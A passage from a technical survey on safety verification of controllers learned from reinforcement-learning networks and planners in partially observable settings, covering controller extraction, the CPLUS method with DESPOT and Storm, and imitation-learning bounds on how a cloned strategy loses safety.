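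The certificate applies to the extracted controller but not to the network, as Carr and colleagues state in both their 2019 and 2021 papers. The controller is only a prediction of what the network would do. Even equal values, as in the evade model, don't prove that the two behave alike, because strategies can succeed equally often but fail in different situations.

Suppose a network drives into a wall after a sequence of observations that occurs once in ten million steps. A recording of a million steps will miss this sequence with probability 0.9. The controller then has no example of the fault and may pass the check, even though the network still has the fault. An engineer who wants to rely on the check must therefore install the controller instead of the network and accept the loss of performance, which was about 0.03 in the drone model.

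### Checking the network itself

Could one verify the network directly and skip the controller? Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish between methods that examine a single decision and methods that cover whole runs. The tools for single decisions are the most mature. They determine whether a network can choose an unsafe action for any input in a given range, which is already NP-hard. A strategy that passes this test in each situation can still fail over a long run, because small errors add up. (Their overview lists the 2021 controller extraction among the single-decision methods, although its model checker does cover whole runs.)

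Recurrent networks are harder to verify because their decisions also depend on the hidden state. One approach copies the network once for every time step and verifies the resulting large memoryless network, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. Another computes a range for each number in the hidden state, which can cause false alarms. For example, if two of the numbers always add up to 1 and each can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the method will also consider the impossible case in which both are 1.

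*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, May 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a program that estimates the share of a recurrent network's possible hidden states that lead to a forbidden action. The user picks a state of the environment, for example a cell next to an obstacle. The program then draws hidden states at random, discards those the network could not have when it arrives in that cell, and counts how many of the rest lead the network to choose a forbidden action. Computing the exact share is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

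The program uses a classifier to decide which hidden states are possible, trained on pairs of states and hidden states from the network's training. The stated error margin is the classifier's measured error rate plus two sampling errors, both bounded by Hoeffding's inequality. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, a 5% margin at 99.9% confidence requires about 10,400 samples to test the classifier and the same number to test the network.

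| Grid | Exact method | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin | Without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.44% | 1.42% | 1.0% | 23.87% |
| 8×8 | 13.01% | 13.37% | 1.05% | 21.24% |
| 16×16 | timed out | 0.79% | 2.61% | 4.94% |

Each percentage is the average share of hidden states that lead to a collision. In the 8×8 row, the exact method also uses the learned classifier and took 18 minutes, while RNN-ProVe took a fraction of a second once the classifier was ready. The last column shows why the classifier is necessary, since most randomly drawn hidden states never occur in practice.

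On the 16×16 grid the margin is larger than the estimate, so the result is compatible with no violations. The margin also looks too small, because the theorem does not account for the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was wrong 1.64% of the time in testing and accepted about 13% of the hidden states drawn. If it errs equally often on the drawn states, wrongly accepted states could make up about 13% of those it accepted.

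Unlike controller extraction, RNN-ProVe tests the network that will run, and it does not need the model's transition probabilities. But its violation rate gives all possible hidden states equal weight, whereas a network may spend almost all its time in a few of them, so the rate does not measure the probability of a safe run. A network with a violation rate of 13% could arrive safely in nearly every run, and one with a rate of 0.79% could crash often if it usually reaches its few bad hidden states.

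## Experiments with controllers learned from a sampling planner

When a controller failed its check, Carr and colleagues could record new runs but could not find out what the demonstrator would do after a particular history. CPLUS, which Chakraborty and colleagues presented in May 2026, can query its demonstrator about any history. The demonstrator is DESPOT, a planning program that estimates good actions by sampling. Because DESPOT plans using only the history, it can benefit from gathering information, unlike a demonstrator that sees the state.

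### Learning a controller from queries

CPLUS builds on L*, an algorithm for learning finite automata that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes two kinds of query the learner can put to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a certain word. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current hypothesis is correct, and receives a counterexample if it is not. When the learner is looking for a controller, it uses membership queries to ask which action comes after a given history.

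Two histories can share a memory node if the demonstrator would act the same way after both, whatever the agent observes next. The learner cannot try every continuation, so it starts with the shortest ones and adds others as needed. It records the results in an observation table, where each row is a sequence of past observations and each column is a possible continuation. Each entry lists the demonstrator's actions during that continuation, or "don't care" if the observations cannot occur in that order.

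The upper part of the table holds the rows that will become the controller's memory nodes, and the lower part extends each of them by one more observation. The table is closed if every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. If a lower row has no match, the learner moves it to the upper part and fills in the new extensions. Once the table is closed, the learner can read a controller off it. An observation leads from a node to the node whose row matches the extended history.

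### Two hypotheses for the coloured grid

In CPLUS, DESPOT supplies the actions and the model checker Storm checks each hypothesis against the safety threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate this on their coloured grid with a threshold of 0.7. The robot starts at the left end of a row of four grey cells, and each move fails with probability 0.1.

DESPOT chooses "right" on the first grey cell and again after a second grey observation. The two rows agree, so the first hypothesis has a single node and moves the robot right whenever the observation is grey. Storm returns the path on which the robot moves right four times and leaves the grid. This path has probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3. The robot would eventually leave the grid with probability 1, since it never stops moving right, but this one path is enough to reject the hypothesis.

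CPLUS then compares the hypothesis with DESPOT along this path. At the fourth grey observation the hypothesis moves right and DESPOT moves up. The learner adds a column for three further grey observations, which separates the rows:

| Grey observations so far | Actions on the next three grey observations | Node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | right, right, right | 1 |
| 1 | right, right, up | 2 |
| 2 | right, up, up | 3 |
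| 3 | up, up, up | 4 |

After four grey observations, the actions are again "up, up, up", so the learner needs no fifth node. The result is the four-node controller that moves right three times and then shuttles up and down. It is safe with probability 0.729 and passes the check.

Each counterexample adds at least one node, so the learner needs at most $n$ hypotheses if a controller with $n$ nodes reproduces the demonstrator's strategy.

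### How DESPOT chooses an action

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that draws $K$ scenarios at random before each decision. Each scenario has a start state, drawn from the current belief, and a list of random numbers that determine the outcome of every later step. In the two-cell corridor, for example, a forward move could fail whenever the number for that step is above 0.9. Within one scenario, a given sequence of actions always leads to the same states and observations.

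The planner searches a tree that contains every action but only the observations that occur in the scenarios. For a depth of $D$ steps, this tree has on the order of $|A|^D K$ nodes, compared with $(|A| \cdot |Z|)^D$ for the full tree of histories. With four actions, three observations, ten steps and 500 scenarios, the smaller tree has about 524 million nodes and the full tree about 62 billion. DESPOT builds only part of the smaller tree. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node, expands the most promising branches and returns the best action when its time runs out. Ye and colleagues used it on models with up to $10^{56}$ states and found that 500 scenarios can be enough for some large models.

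A strategy may do well in the sampled scenarios by luck. If DESPOT drew only ten scenarios for the corridor, the first move would succeed in all of them with probability 0.35. In that case, turning after a single move would look perfect, although it fails one time in ten. DESPOT therefore maximises $\hat V_\pi - c\,|\pi|$, where $\hat V_\pi$ is the average reward of strategy $\pi$ in the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is its size and $c$ is a constant. The penalty favours small strategies, which are less likely to overfit the sample.

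Ye and colleagues prove that this works well if a small, near-optimal strategy exists and $K$ is large enough for that strategy's size. Their bound concerns discounted reward, holds only with high probability, and does not rule out rare failures. If the robot reaches cell 2 within three moves with probability 0.999, it does so in all of 500 sampled scenarios with probability 0.61. DESPOT then cannot distinguish 0.999 from certainty, whereas Storm computes the difference exactly.

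Since DESPOT samples anew each time, it might choose different actions for the same history. CPLUS stores every answer and reuses it.

### Safety as discounted reward

DESPOT maximises discounted reward, so Chakraborty and colleagues had to translate safety into rewards. The agent receives −1 when it first enters a bad state and 0 at all other times. If it enters a bad state at step $t$ with probability $p_t$, and the discount factor is $\beta$, adding 1 to its expected reward gives the score

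$$1 - \sum_{t} \beta^t p_t .$$

For $\beta = 1$, the score would be the probability of staying safe forever. For smaller values, it overestimates this probability because late crashes count for less.

The experiments used DESPOT's default discount factor of $\beta = 0.95$. A crash after 10 steps therefore counts 0.60 times as much as an immediate one, a crash after 50 steps 0.077 times and a crash after 100 steps 0.006 times. The planner would choose a certain crash in 50 steps over a 10% risk of an immediate crash. Chakraborty and colleagues call the fixed discount a proof of concept. They did not quantify the error for each task, and they acknowledge that tasks with longer horizons may be more sensitive to it.

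They also state that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a discount factor for which a strategy with a score above $\alpha$ is safe with probability above $\alpha - \varepsilon$. Their proof fixes the strategy before choosing the discount factor, so a suitable factor exists for each strategy, but one factor may not suit all of them. Suppose a robot can wait safely indefinitely. For any discount factor $\beta$ below 1, it can wait so long before driving into a wall that its score is almost 1, although its probability of staying safe is 0.

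### The two theorems

The first theorem about CPLUS is that every controller it returns is safe with probability above $\alpha$ in the model. This follows because CPLUS returns a controller only after Storm has checked it. A poor planner or a badly chosen discount can prevent CPLUS from finding a controller but cannot make it return an unsafe one.

The second theorem gives a condition for success. CPLUS terminates with a controller if DESPOT's strategy is safe enough and a controller with finitely many nodes can represent it. To see why, suppose that a hypothesis fails and Storm lists crash paths with a total probability above $1-\alpha$. If DESPOT chose the same actions along all these paths, it would crash at least as often and would not be safe enough either. At least one path must therefore contain a history after which DESPOT acts differently, and the learner uses it to add a column.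 This can happen only finitely often if DESPOT's strategy has finitely many nodes. (The proof overlooks hypotheses whose probability of safety is exactly $\alpha$, for which no finite list of paths may be long enough.)

The published theorem requires a discounted score above $\alpha + \varepsilon$ and relies on the statement with the reversed order. The argument is sound if DESPOT's actual probability of safety must exceed $\alpha + \varepsilon$ instead.

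CPLUS reports failure if it finds no disagreement on any of the listed paths. In that case, DESPOT's own strategy misses the threshold, but another strategy might still meet it.

The finite-memory condition is hard to verify. An earlier theorem in the same paper shows that some finite-state controller meets the threshold if any strategy does, but DESPOT need not follow such a controller. If two actions are about equally good, DESPOT's choices may depend on the scenarios it samples and form no pattern that a finite-state controller could reproduce. CPLUS can still succeed because it stops at the first hypothesis that passes and does not need to copy DESPOT's strategy completely.

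### Where CPLUS succeeded and failed

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with Storm's belief exploration and PAYNT's search for small controllers, giving each tool ten minutes per task. The table shows some of the results, with the required probability in brackets. For Storm, the table gives the probability its strategy achieved.

| Task | CPLUS with DESPOT | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
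| hallway-simple-50 (0.99) | 53 nodes, 139 s | none | 1.00 in 1 s |
| cards-removed-5 (0.5) | 118 nodes, 45 s | none | 0.85 in 8 s |
| cards-added-4 (0.5) | 356 nodes, 225 s | none | 0.56 in under 1 s |
| cards-added-5 (0.5) | none | none | 0.51 in 93 s |
| refuel (0.5) | 3 nodes, 5 s | 1 node, 0.07 s | 0.72 in 289 s |

In hallway-simple-50, the robot has to go right 50 times and then down. The strategy is simple, but a controller needs about 50 nodes to count the moves, far more than PAYNT can search through. CPLUS found such a controller with its second hypothesis. Storm had only 156 beliefs to explore and finished in a second.

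CPLUS handles such tasks only with a deadline, here 100 steps. Without a deadline, a robot may fail by wandering forever, which no finite path can show. A controller that arrives before the deadline with the required probability also meets the requirement without a deadline.

In the card games, someone secretly removes one card from a deck of $N$ different cards or adds a duplicate. The player draws a card at random, puts it back and repeats this until she guesses which card is missing or doubled. She has $2N$ steps, so if one of three cards is missing, she can draw five times before she has to guess. With probability 1/16 she sees the same card every time and must choose between the other two, so her best chance of success is $1 - 1/32 \approx 0.97$. Storm's strategy achieves this value.

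A duplicate is harder to find because the player must track how often each card has appeared. The controller for four cards and a duplicate has 356 nodes, so with 12 possible observations, the lower part of the learner's table has about 4,000 rows. Chakraborty and colleagues list large observation sets as a weakness of L*. On cards-added-5, CPLUS found nothing in ten minutes. Storm's 0.51 shows that a good enough strategy exists, but if 0.51 is close to the best possible value, a planner can make hardly any mistakes if it is to find one.

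CPLUS also had trouble with random grids in which one cell in ten is a hole. The robot starts in a random safe cell, and all safe cells look alike. At a threshold of 0.2, both CPLUS and PAYNT solved all twenty grids. At 0.5 the results were:

| Grid | Solved by CPLUS | Solved by PAYNT |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10×10 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 15×15 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 20×20 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

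PAYNT's controllers have one node, and it took at most 0.01 seconds to find each of them. A one-node controller always moves the robot in the same direction, so the edge of the grid must stop the robot without harming it. The robot is safe if no hole lies between its starting cell and the edge. For a random direction, the probability that the robot is safe is about 0.82 on a 5×5 grid and 0.44 on a 20×20 grid, which explains why the threshold of 0.5 becomes difficult to meet as the grid grows. PAYNT can try all the directions and keep the best. The discount may have contributed to CPLUS's failures, because it lowers the value DESPOT gives to reaching a place where the robot can stay for ever.

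Storm explored millions of beliefs on these grids but could not guarantee any probability above 0, because it had no safe strategy for the beliefs at which it stopped.

On every task that CPLUS solved, either Storm or PAYNT also met the threshold. The advantage of CPLUS is that it succeeded on some tasks where PAYNT failed and on others where Storm failed. It was also occasionally much faster. In a version of the game with three cards, a duplicate and no fixed deadline, CPLUS took 9 seconds and Storm took 183, while PAYNT found nothing. These times are not strictly comparable, because Storm looks for the best value it can find and does not stop at the threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running several tools side by side.

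Other strategies can also replace DESPOT as the demonstrator. With Storm's strategy, the time for hallway-simple-50 fell from 139 to 23 seconds, and the controller for cards-added-4 shrank from 356 nodes to 108. This works only where Storm finds a good strategy.

### Learning from a finished strategy

*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applied L* to strategies that Storm had already computed. Such a strategy lists an action for every explored belief, which makes it long and hard to read. The learner compares its hypothesis with this list, not with a safety requirement, so it copies a bad strategy as faithfully as a good one. A model checker then computes the value of the copy.

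More than 80% of the learned controllers have fewer than ten nodes, and in one case a 12-node controller replaced 4,517 beliefs.

Storm's list has gaps where its exploration stopped. Bork and colleagues keep Storm's simple cut-off strategy there or fill the gaps in one of two other ways. One method chooses at random among the actions that the controller takes elsewhere under the same observation, in the same proportions. The other leaves the action open and lets the program pick whatever makes the controller smallest. Either method can help or do harm:

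| Model | Measure | Storm | Random choice | Smallest controller | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid-avoid-4-01 | probability of success | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| maze-alex | expected cost | 8.77 | 22.2 | 7.09 | 7.09 |
| problem-storm-extended | expected cost | 3,009 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| rocks-12 | expected cost | 38 | 38 | infinite | timed out |

On the first model, PAYNT took 726 seconds, while Storm and the learner together took less than one second. Learning is so fast on most models that Bork and colleagues suggest trying every method and keeping the best controller. Choosing the best one requires computing each controller's value first. The controller in the last row agrees with Storm's list wherever the list has an entry, but its cost is infinite because it does not reliably reach its goal.

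With DESPOT, CPLUS does not compute a full strategy in advance, because it queries only the histories that the learner needs. It also checks the requirement directly instead of comparing against a list, so it can stop as soon as a partial copy of the strategy is safe enough.

### A guarantee for the controller and a guarantee of finding one

Chakraborty and colleagues write that methods for extracting controllers from recurrent networks "do not provide formal guarantees". But Carr and colleagues, who developed one such method, describe the result of their model checking as "hard guarantees" for the extracted controller. Hudák and colleagues, who developed another, also evaluate their extracted controllers exactly. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the three main steps of such a method as extracting the controller, verifying it, and improving it.

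The developers are right about finished controllers, because they check them the same way CPLUS does. A controller that passes with probability 0.95 has the same guarantee whether it came from a network or from L*. DESPOT and the networks themselves remain unverified.

The methods differ in whether they are guaranteed to find a controller. Carr and colleagues state that their method may not reach the optimum, and retraining may not correct the fault that the checker found. The termination theorem for CPLUS adds the guarantee that a failed check always leads to a correction if the planner's strategy is safe enough.

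This guarantee is weak in practice because users cannot tell beforehand whether DESPOT's strategy meets the conditions, and the theorem does not bound the running time. Listing all controllers in order of size has a stronger guarantee, but the search would take impractically long for a task that needs a controller with 50 nodes.

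## Theory of imitation: how a cloned strategy loses safety

Before a model checker evaluates a clone, the main evidence about it is how well it predicts the demonstrator's actions. Imitation theorems bound how much can go wrong when the clone acts alone, based on its prediction error. They also explain why some clones fail no matter how many demonstrations they are trained on.

### From prediction errors to unsafe runs

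Suppose a demonstrator and its clone receive the same observations. On the demonstrator's own runs, the clone would choose a different action with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step. Now imagine one run under the demonstrator and one under the clone, with the same random numbers deciding every slip of the wheels. The two runs stay identical until the clone first disagrees, and up to that step the demonstrator has been in every one of these situations itself. The probability that the runs separate within $T$ steps is therefore at most $\varepsilon T$. A run that is unsafe only under the clone must have separated first, so

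$$\Pr_{\text{clone}}(\text{unsafe within } T) \;\le\; \Pr_{\text{demonstrator}}(\text{unsafe within } T) + \varepsilon T .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the clone adds at most 0.1 to the probability of an unsafe run. It adds exactly that much if it makes a single mistake in one run out of ten and the mistake is always fatal. The bound reaches 1 at 1,000 steps, so it gives no information about safety without a time limit.

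The bound is often far too pessimistic, because many disagreements are harmless. The recurrent networks of Carr and colleagues mispredicted at least one action in ten, which makes the bound useless from the tenth step on. Yet some of the controllers extracted from these networks reached the goal safely with probability above 0.9.

### Accumulated cost and DAgger

The best-known result on cloning, from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), covers tasks with a cost between 0 and 1 at every step. A robot can crash only once, but a car that has left the road may incur the full cost at every remaining step. A single disagreement can then add a cost of up to $T$, and since a run contains one with probability at most $\varepsilon T$, the expected extra cost is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. In the example above, that is the full cost of 10 of the 100 steps. The worst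 case is a clone that errs only at the first step, in one run out of ten, and never recovers. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the expected extra cost is about 5.

The clone cannot recover after leaving the road because the demonstrator never left it, so the recording has no examples of how to get back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). It trains a first clone on the demonstrator's runs and then lets the clone drive. The demonstrator labels every situation the clone gets into with its own choice of action. DAgger adds these labels to the data, trains the next clone on all of it, and repeats. CPLUS does something similar when it queries DESPOT about histories on a hypothesis's own crash paths.

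If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the clone's own runs, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always get the car back on the road at a cost of 3, the limit is 0.3 instead of 10. For safety, we can set the cost of a crash to 1 and all other costs to 0, so that $u$ is the most that one wrong action can raise the probability of a crash. The full theorem for DAgger also adds a constant to the bound. The constant matters little for a long run with a cost at every step, but it can make a bound on a probability meaningless, so a safety guarantee needs more rounds of training.

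Including labels from a clone's own runs in its training can make it succeed more often, even when the total number of labels stays the same. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target, while the arm blocked the camera's view. The demonstrator saw the position of every object. A clone trained on 26,373 labels from the demonstrator's runs alone succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. A clone trained on the same number of labels, some of them from its own runs, succeeded in 87.8%.

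### How many demonstrations a clone needs

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) counts whole runs that contain any disagreement, instead of single steps, and shows that the number of demonstrations cloning needs does not have to grow with the square of the run length. For years, researchers had taken the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound to mean that it must.

The coloured grid world of Chakraborty and colleagues, which has 281 trillion deterministic four-node controllers, shows why this helps. Suppose the demonstrator follows one of these controllers, and we clone it by picking any controller that agrees with every recorded action. A controller that disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in more than 1% of runs will match all of 3,800 independent runs with probability at most $0.99^{3800} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-17}$. The probability that any such controller among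 the 281 trillion matches them all is below 0.01. With 99% confidence, the clone's probability of staying safe is at most 0.01 lower than the demonstrator's, whatever the length of the runs. The recorded runs must be as long as the runs that the guarantee covers, so this too fails to guarantee safety for ever.

Foster and colleagues prove a general version for clones trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for networks that predict probabilities. If the demonstrator is deterministic and belongs to a set $\Pi$ of candidate strategies, then after $n$ demonstrations the clone's expected loss is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

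$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward of a run. For safety, $R$ is 1. For a reward at every step, $R$ is $T$, so the number of demonstrations grows linearly with the run length and not quadratically. Foster and colleagues also show that no method can beat this linear growth in general, even if it can query the demonstrator and mistakes are easy to correct. DAgger can still help if the strategy has separate parameters for every time step. If the demonstrator acts at random, the error may shrink only with $1/\sqrt n$.

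The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound itself is still correct for a given error rate. More recent work examines what happens when the assumptions behind the better result fail:

- **The clone cannot represent the demonstrator's strategy.** *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the error can then grow with the run length, and that efficient algorithms have little hope of avoiding this in the worst case.
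- **Actions are continuous.** A steering angle never matches exactly, so counting disagreements no longer works. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with the run length even in seemingly harmless systems.
- **The demonstrator makes slips.** Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask for a clone as good as the demonstrator would be without the slips. With recordings alone, the number of runs has to grow exponentially with their length. For a slip rate of 5%, the factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about $10^{22}$ for 1,000. If the demonstrator labels the clone's own runs, growth with the square of the length is enough, although the labels contain slips as well.

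Robotics engineers often have a network predict several actions at once, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers an explanation of why this works. The error of a memoryless clone can grow like $2^T$, while predicting $k$ actions at a time limits this to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For $T = 20$ steps and $k = 5$, that is 1,296 instead of about a million. A clone that predicts one action at a time from an earlier state achieves the same reduction, so the benefit comes from using past states rather than from making fewer decisions.

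### Two doors and a demonstrator who can see behind them

An agent faces two doors. One leads to the goal and the other to a bad state, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent can open a door or listen first. Listening correctly identifies the safe door with probability 0.85.

A privileged demonstrator sees which door is safe and opens it every time. Half of its recorded actions are "left" and half are "right", and the observations don't distinguish the two cases, so the clone opens a door at random and is safe with probability 0.5. Listening once and trusting the result would raise this to 0.85, and taking the majority result of three independent listens would raise it to 0.94. The clone never listens because the demonstrator never had to, which is the same problem the rover had when it never inspected a rock.

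The coupling bound also holds here. The clone disagrees with the demonstrator half the time, so the bound allows a loss of 0.5. More data will not reduce this $\varepsilon$. DAgger doesn't help either, since the demonstrator's label is always a door.

Suppose an engineer forces the clone to listen before it opens a door. The labels now match the sound 85% of the time, so the clone can learn what the sound means. If it always takes the more likely action, it is safe with probability 0.85. If it copies the demonstrator's frequencies, it follows the sound only 85% of the time and is safe with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$.

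Memory can even make a clone less safe. Suppose the agent points at a door, hears the sound, and then opens a door. The demonstrator always points at the safe door and opens it. A clone that remembers its last action learns to open whichever door it pointed at, since this rule is always right in the data and the sound is right only 85% of the time. When it acts on its own, the clone points at random and ignores the sound, so it is safe with probability 0.5. DAgger does help here, because on the clone's own runs the door it points at is unrelated to which door is safe. With enough labels from these runs, the clone learns to follow the sound.

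*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) introduced the term "imitation gap" for the harm done by such a difference in information. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, split the clone's training error into two parts. Let $D$ be the demonstrator's action distribution, $\bar D$ its average over all situations that look the same to the clone, and $p$ the clone's own distribution. Then

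$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,p) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\bar D) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar D\,\|\,p),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Training can reduce only the last term. At the two doors, the term before it is one bit, the answer to the question "left or right?". *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy: the best possible agreement with the demonstrator depends on what the clone observes and not on its architecture. One can estimate this ceiling from the data by checking how often the demonstrator acts the same way in cases that look similar to the clone.

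Dai and colleagues found the two-door problem in AI models that answer questions about images. The demonstrator receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image, and the clone receives the whole image and a zoom tool. Before training, the model used the zoom tool for every question. After training with any one of four published methods of this kind, it used the tool for 7% to 59% of questions and said "yes" to false claims about the image 14 to 28 percentage points more often.

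A perfect demonstrator may teach a student nothing. In an example from *PAST* (2026), a student writes $T$ random bits and succeeds only if they are all equal, which for $T = 10$ has probability 1/512. The demonstrator knows the last bit of the student's attempt in advance and gives it as the label at every position, a rule that always succeeds when the demonstrator writes the string itself. But the student cannot predict the last bit from the bits it has written so far, so its best prediction stays at 50:50 and training changes nothing. If the student instead cloned strings written by the demonstrator, rather than learning from labels on its own attempts, it would see only constant strings and learn to repeat its first bit.

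### When a privileged demonstrator works

Many robots learn successfully from privileged demonstrators, so the gap must often be small. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study when it is small in *To Distill or Decide?*. In their model, each observation identifies the state with probability at least $1-\delta$ and may be misleading otherwise. They measure the agent's uncertainty as the probability that the most likely state in its belief is wrong. If the clone draws a state from its belief and does what the demonstrator would do there, its runs differ from the demonstrator's by at most twice the sum of this uncertainty over a run.

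If actions have deterministic effects, each observation adds to what the agent already knows, and the uncertainty soon disappears. The total difference is then of order $\delta$, however long the run. A clone that sees only the last $L$ observations has an additional error of at most

$$2T\sqrt{|S|}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

For 100 states, 100 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 0.007 with ten observations, but with three observations it is above 1, which makes it useless. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a variant of DAgger that trains a separate strategy for each step.

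Random effects can keep the agent uncertain about the state. In the extreme case, the state changes completely at random at every step, so remembering old observations doesn't help, and the agent misjudges the state with a probability of order $\delta$ each time. The difference between the clone and a demonstrator that sees the state then grows like $\delta T$ until it reaches a constant. The clone may still be as good as any strategy that relies on the same sensor.

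Song and colleagues compared cloning with reinforcement learning on three simulated walking tasks. Both methods saw only the last few camera images, while the demonstrator saw the full state. Without motor noise, DAgger achieved the best results on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. Plain behaviour cloning kept up on the easiest task but not on the two harder ones. With higher levels of random noise added to each motor command, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and only reinforcement learning sometimes benefited from additional images.

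Song and colleagues also varied run length from 50 to 450 steps. The losses from behaviour cloning grew strongly with run length, whereas Foster and colleagues had found little or no growth in similar tasks where the clone could represent the demonstrator's strategy. Song and colleagues conclude that missing information may be a more fundamental cause of growing errors than a shortage of data. They did not study tasks like the two doors, where the agent must act to get information.

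### Changing the demonstrator or adding a reward

The most direct remedy is a demonstrator that has to look for information itself, like the human players of 2018 or DESPOT.

*Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a simulated robot that searches a building for objects such as chairs. One demonstrator had access to every object's location and planned the best route. Another had information only about the rooms it had seen and which kinds of room usually contain the object, so it had to search. The first demonstrator collected more objects, but its clone found only 65.5% of the objects within 2,000 steps, compared with 72.7% for the clone of the searching demonstrator.

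*RAIL* (2026) keeps the privileged demonstrator but trains it under a restriction to information that the clone can also obtain. Song and colleagues tried a milder change, training the demonstrator with more motor noise than the task had. This makes the demonstrator act more similarly in similar states, so a clone that confuses two such states does less harm. Its clones did better than those of a demonstrator trained for the exact task, but only if the task itself was noisy.

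Another remedy is to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The 2020 study on the imitation gap proposed ADVISOR, which relies less on imitation and more on reward when the clone cannot infer the demonstrator's action. At the two doors, reward would favour listening, since it raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.85. Dai and colleagues reward their model for zooming in on the region the demonstrator saw, and separately train it to recognise when it needs to zoom. The model still zoomed in for 87% of questions. Its smaller version answered 82.2% of questions correctly, compared with 76.8% for a standard clone.

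### How much memory an imitator needs

A clone may also fail because it forgets what it has observed. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the least memory that can reproduce a given demonstrator exactly. In the paper's example, a robot sees which side to grasp an object on and which of two slots to place it in, and then waits. While it waits, its next action depends on neither cue, but it has to remember both, which takes two bits, or four memory nodes. After the grasp it needs one bit, and after placing the object it needs none. If a display shows the slot again before the robot needs it, the robot does not have to remember the slot.

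As in L*, two histories are compatible, meaning they can share a memory node, if the demonstrator acts the same way after both and after every continuation they have in common. Li and colleagues prove that if compatibility is transitive, its equivalence classes give the exact minimum number of memory nodes. Otherwise, finding the minimum requires a search over possible groupings of histories.

A cloned strategy can store much less information than a belief does. In one task, an object has one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the mass never affects the demonstrator's choices, so the robot doesn't need to remember it. The learned clones stored at most 0.1 bit while they grasped the object. A network that also had to identify the mass stored up to 8.7 bits.

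Learning to use the minimum memory can be hard even when that minimum is known. In a standard memory test, none of 32 training runs learned to retain two or three bits over 100 steps. The theory also assumes that the history determines what the demonstrator does. This excludes the two-door example, where an agent that has never listened has no information to remember. Shao (2025), in the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers an intermediate case, where the demonstrator sees hidden variables that leave traces in the history. A clone that uses the history can recover some of this information, and Shao proves how fast its performance improves with more data.

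### Which bounds are safety guarantees

A bound on reward is a safety guarantee if it holds for a reward of 1 for a safe run and 0 for any other. Imitation has an advantage over reinforcement learning because the learner doesn't use a reward, so bounds such as that of Foster and colleagues hold for every reward with the same range, including this one. A bound for reinforcement learning covers only the reward used in training. If a robot is rewarded for walking fast, for example, the bound doesn't guarantee that it won't fall down stairs.

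| Result | What it limits | Safety guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling bound, $\varepsilon T$ | probability of an unsafe run | yes, for $T$ steps |
| Ross and Bagnell, $T^2\varepsilon$ | accumulated cost | no useful one, since $\varepsilon T$ is stronger |
| DAgger, $uT\varepsilon$ | accumulated cost | yes, if only a crash has a cost and training has enough rounds |
| Foster and colleagues | loss for any reward with a given range | yes, for runs as long as the demonstrations |
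| Sriraman and colleagues | the same, compared with a demonstrator without slips | yes, for runs of a fixed length |
| Song and colleagues, deterministic effects | difference between the distributions of whole runs | yes, if $\delta$ is small and $L$ large enough |
| Li and colleagues, exact minimum | memory of a perfect copy | yes, but only for a perfect copy |
| Comparisons of demonstrators and training methods | average performance in tests | no |

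Each "yes" in the table is relative to a demonstrator. If the demonstrator's safety is unknown, as with the human player of 2018, the safety of even an error-free clone is unknown. A model checker can assess a strategy's safety without comparing it to a demonstrator.

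## Tests and guarantees when the model may be wrong

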